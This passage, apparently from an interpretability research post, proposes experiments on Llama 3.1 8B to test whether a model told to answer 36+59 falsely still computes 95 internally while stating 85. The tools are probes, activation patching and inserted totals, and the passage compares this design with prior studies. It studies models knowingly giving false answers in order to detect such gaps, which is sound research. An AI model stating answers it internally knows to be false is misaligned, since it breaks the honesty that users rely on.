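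Smith and colleagues suggest comparing what the model does in closely related situations. If the model later had to pay the bill from its own budget, for instance, the amount it set aside would be some evidence of which total it accepted. Without such evidence, the circuit supports only the narrower conclusion that the network computed 95 while the model stated 85.

### A test on 36 + 59

An experiment could test most of the argument in a model such as Llama 3.1 8B, which writes 95 as one token. The researcher would use two instructions, one to give exactly ten less than the sum and one to give any wrong number.

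Researchers would start by fitting a code for a+b to the last-token activation on several thousand correct answers, then test it on held-out sums. To distinguish 85 from 95, which are 36° apart on the period-100 circle, the angle read from the activation must be within 18° of the correct one. Because the total and the upcoming answer are the same number on truthful runs, the fitted code may track either one.

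The next step is to apply this reader to the false runs without retraining it. A reader retrained under the ten-less instruction could learn to get 95 by adding ten to the planned 85. If the original reader outputs 95 while the model states 85, it can't simply be reading the upcoming answer.

The researcher would then copy the activation into a neutral prompt such as 12+30=, which normally gives 42. Copying the whole activation might also carry over the instruction or a planned 85. Copying only the code for the sum avoids this but risks the illusion that Makelov and colleagues describe, so the researcher should try both. Either patch might also give the later layers 36 and 59, which they could then add. As a control, the researcher should copy an activation from a run where the model only has to write "thirty-six plus fifty-nine". If that also makes the neutral prompt produce 95, the original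 patch is probably transferring the operands.

After that, the researcher would change the code on the false run itself. Let s be the total they insert and y the answer the model states. Over many insertions, they could fit

y = α + βs

If the model subtracts 10 from the total, α is about −10 and β about 1, so inserting 96 gives 86. If it has memorised 85, then β is 0 and α is 85.

This formula doesn't suit the instruction to give any wrong number, because 85 is still a wrong answer when the total is 96. For that instruction, the researcher should insert 85 as the total. A model that checks the total to avoid stating it should then stop answering 85, while a model that picks numbers without using the total should keep giving that answer.

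Finally, researchers would run the same reader on slips and on calculations that the model gets wrong in every format, such as long sums or large products. These comparisons would show whether finding 95 when the model is told to answer falsely distinguishes that case from other errors, and whether the reader is computing the answer itself.

| Result | What it would show |
|---|---|
| The unchanged reader finds 95 on false runs | The total is present in the same form as on truthful runs |
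| It finds 85 | The reader tracks the upcoming answer, or the model had a false total by that layer |
| It finds neither | The circuit probably didn't run, or the instruction changed the code |
| The neutral prompt gives 95, but not with the operand control | Later layers can use what the false run had worked out |
| The false answer follows the inserted total | The model derives its false answer from the total |
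| The false answer stays the same | It came by another route, or a backup restored the total |
| The reader finds 95 on instructed runs but rarely finds the true total in slips | The two kinds of false answer have different causes |
| The reader finds true totals that the model never states in any format | The reader may be calculating them itself, so its other readings are weak evidence |

The first two results supporting the argument would not show whether the model used the 95. The strongest single result would be a false answer that shifts with the inserted total, provided that the shift holds across many sums and patching the whole activation has a matching effect.

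Researchers have carried out most of these steps separately. Kantamneni and Tegmark located a code for a+b on correct sums and patched it. Mallen and colleagues applied probes trained in truthful contexts to false ones without retraining, but their models judged finished equations. Feucht and colleagues applied the neutral-prompt step to slips. They copied internal totals from month questions that the model had answered wrongly into addition prompts, and the model often gave the correct total. Merin replaced activations from which a probe could read an intermediate result and found that the answers hardly depended on them, so changing the code is necessary to test whether the model uses it. No published study appears to have inserted a different total while a model was giving a false sum on instruction, or to have compared such runs with slips using one fixed reader.
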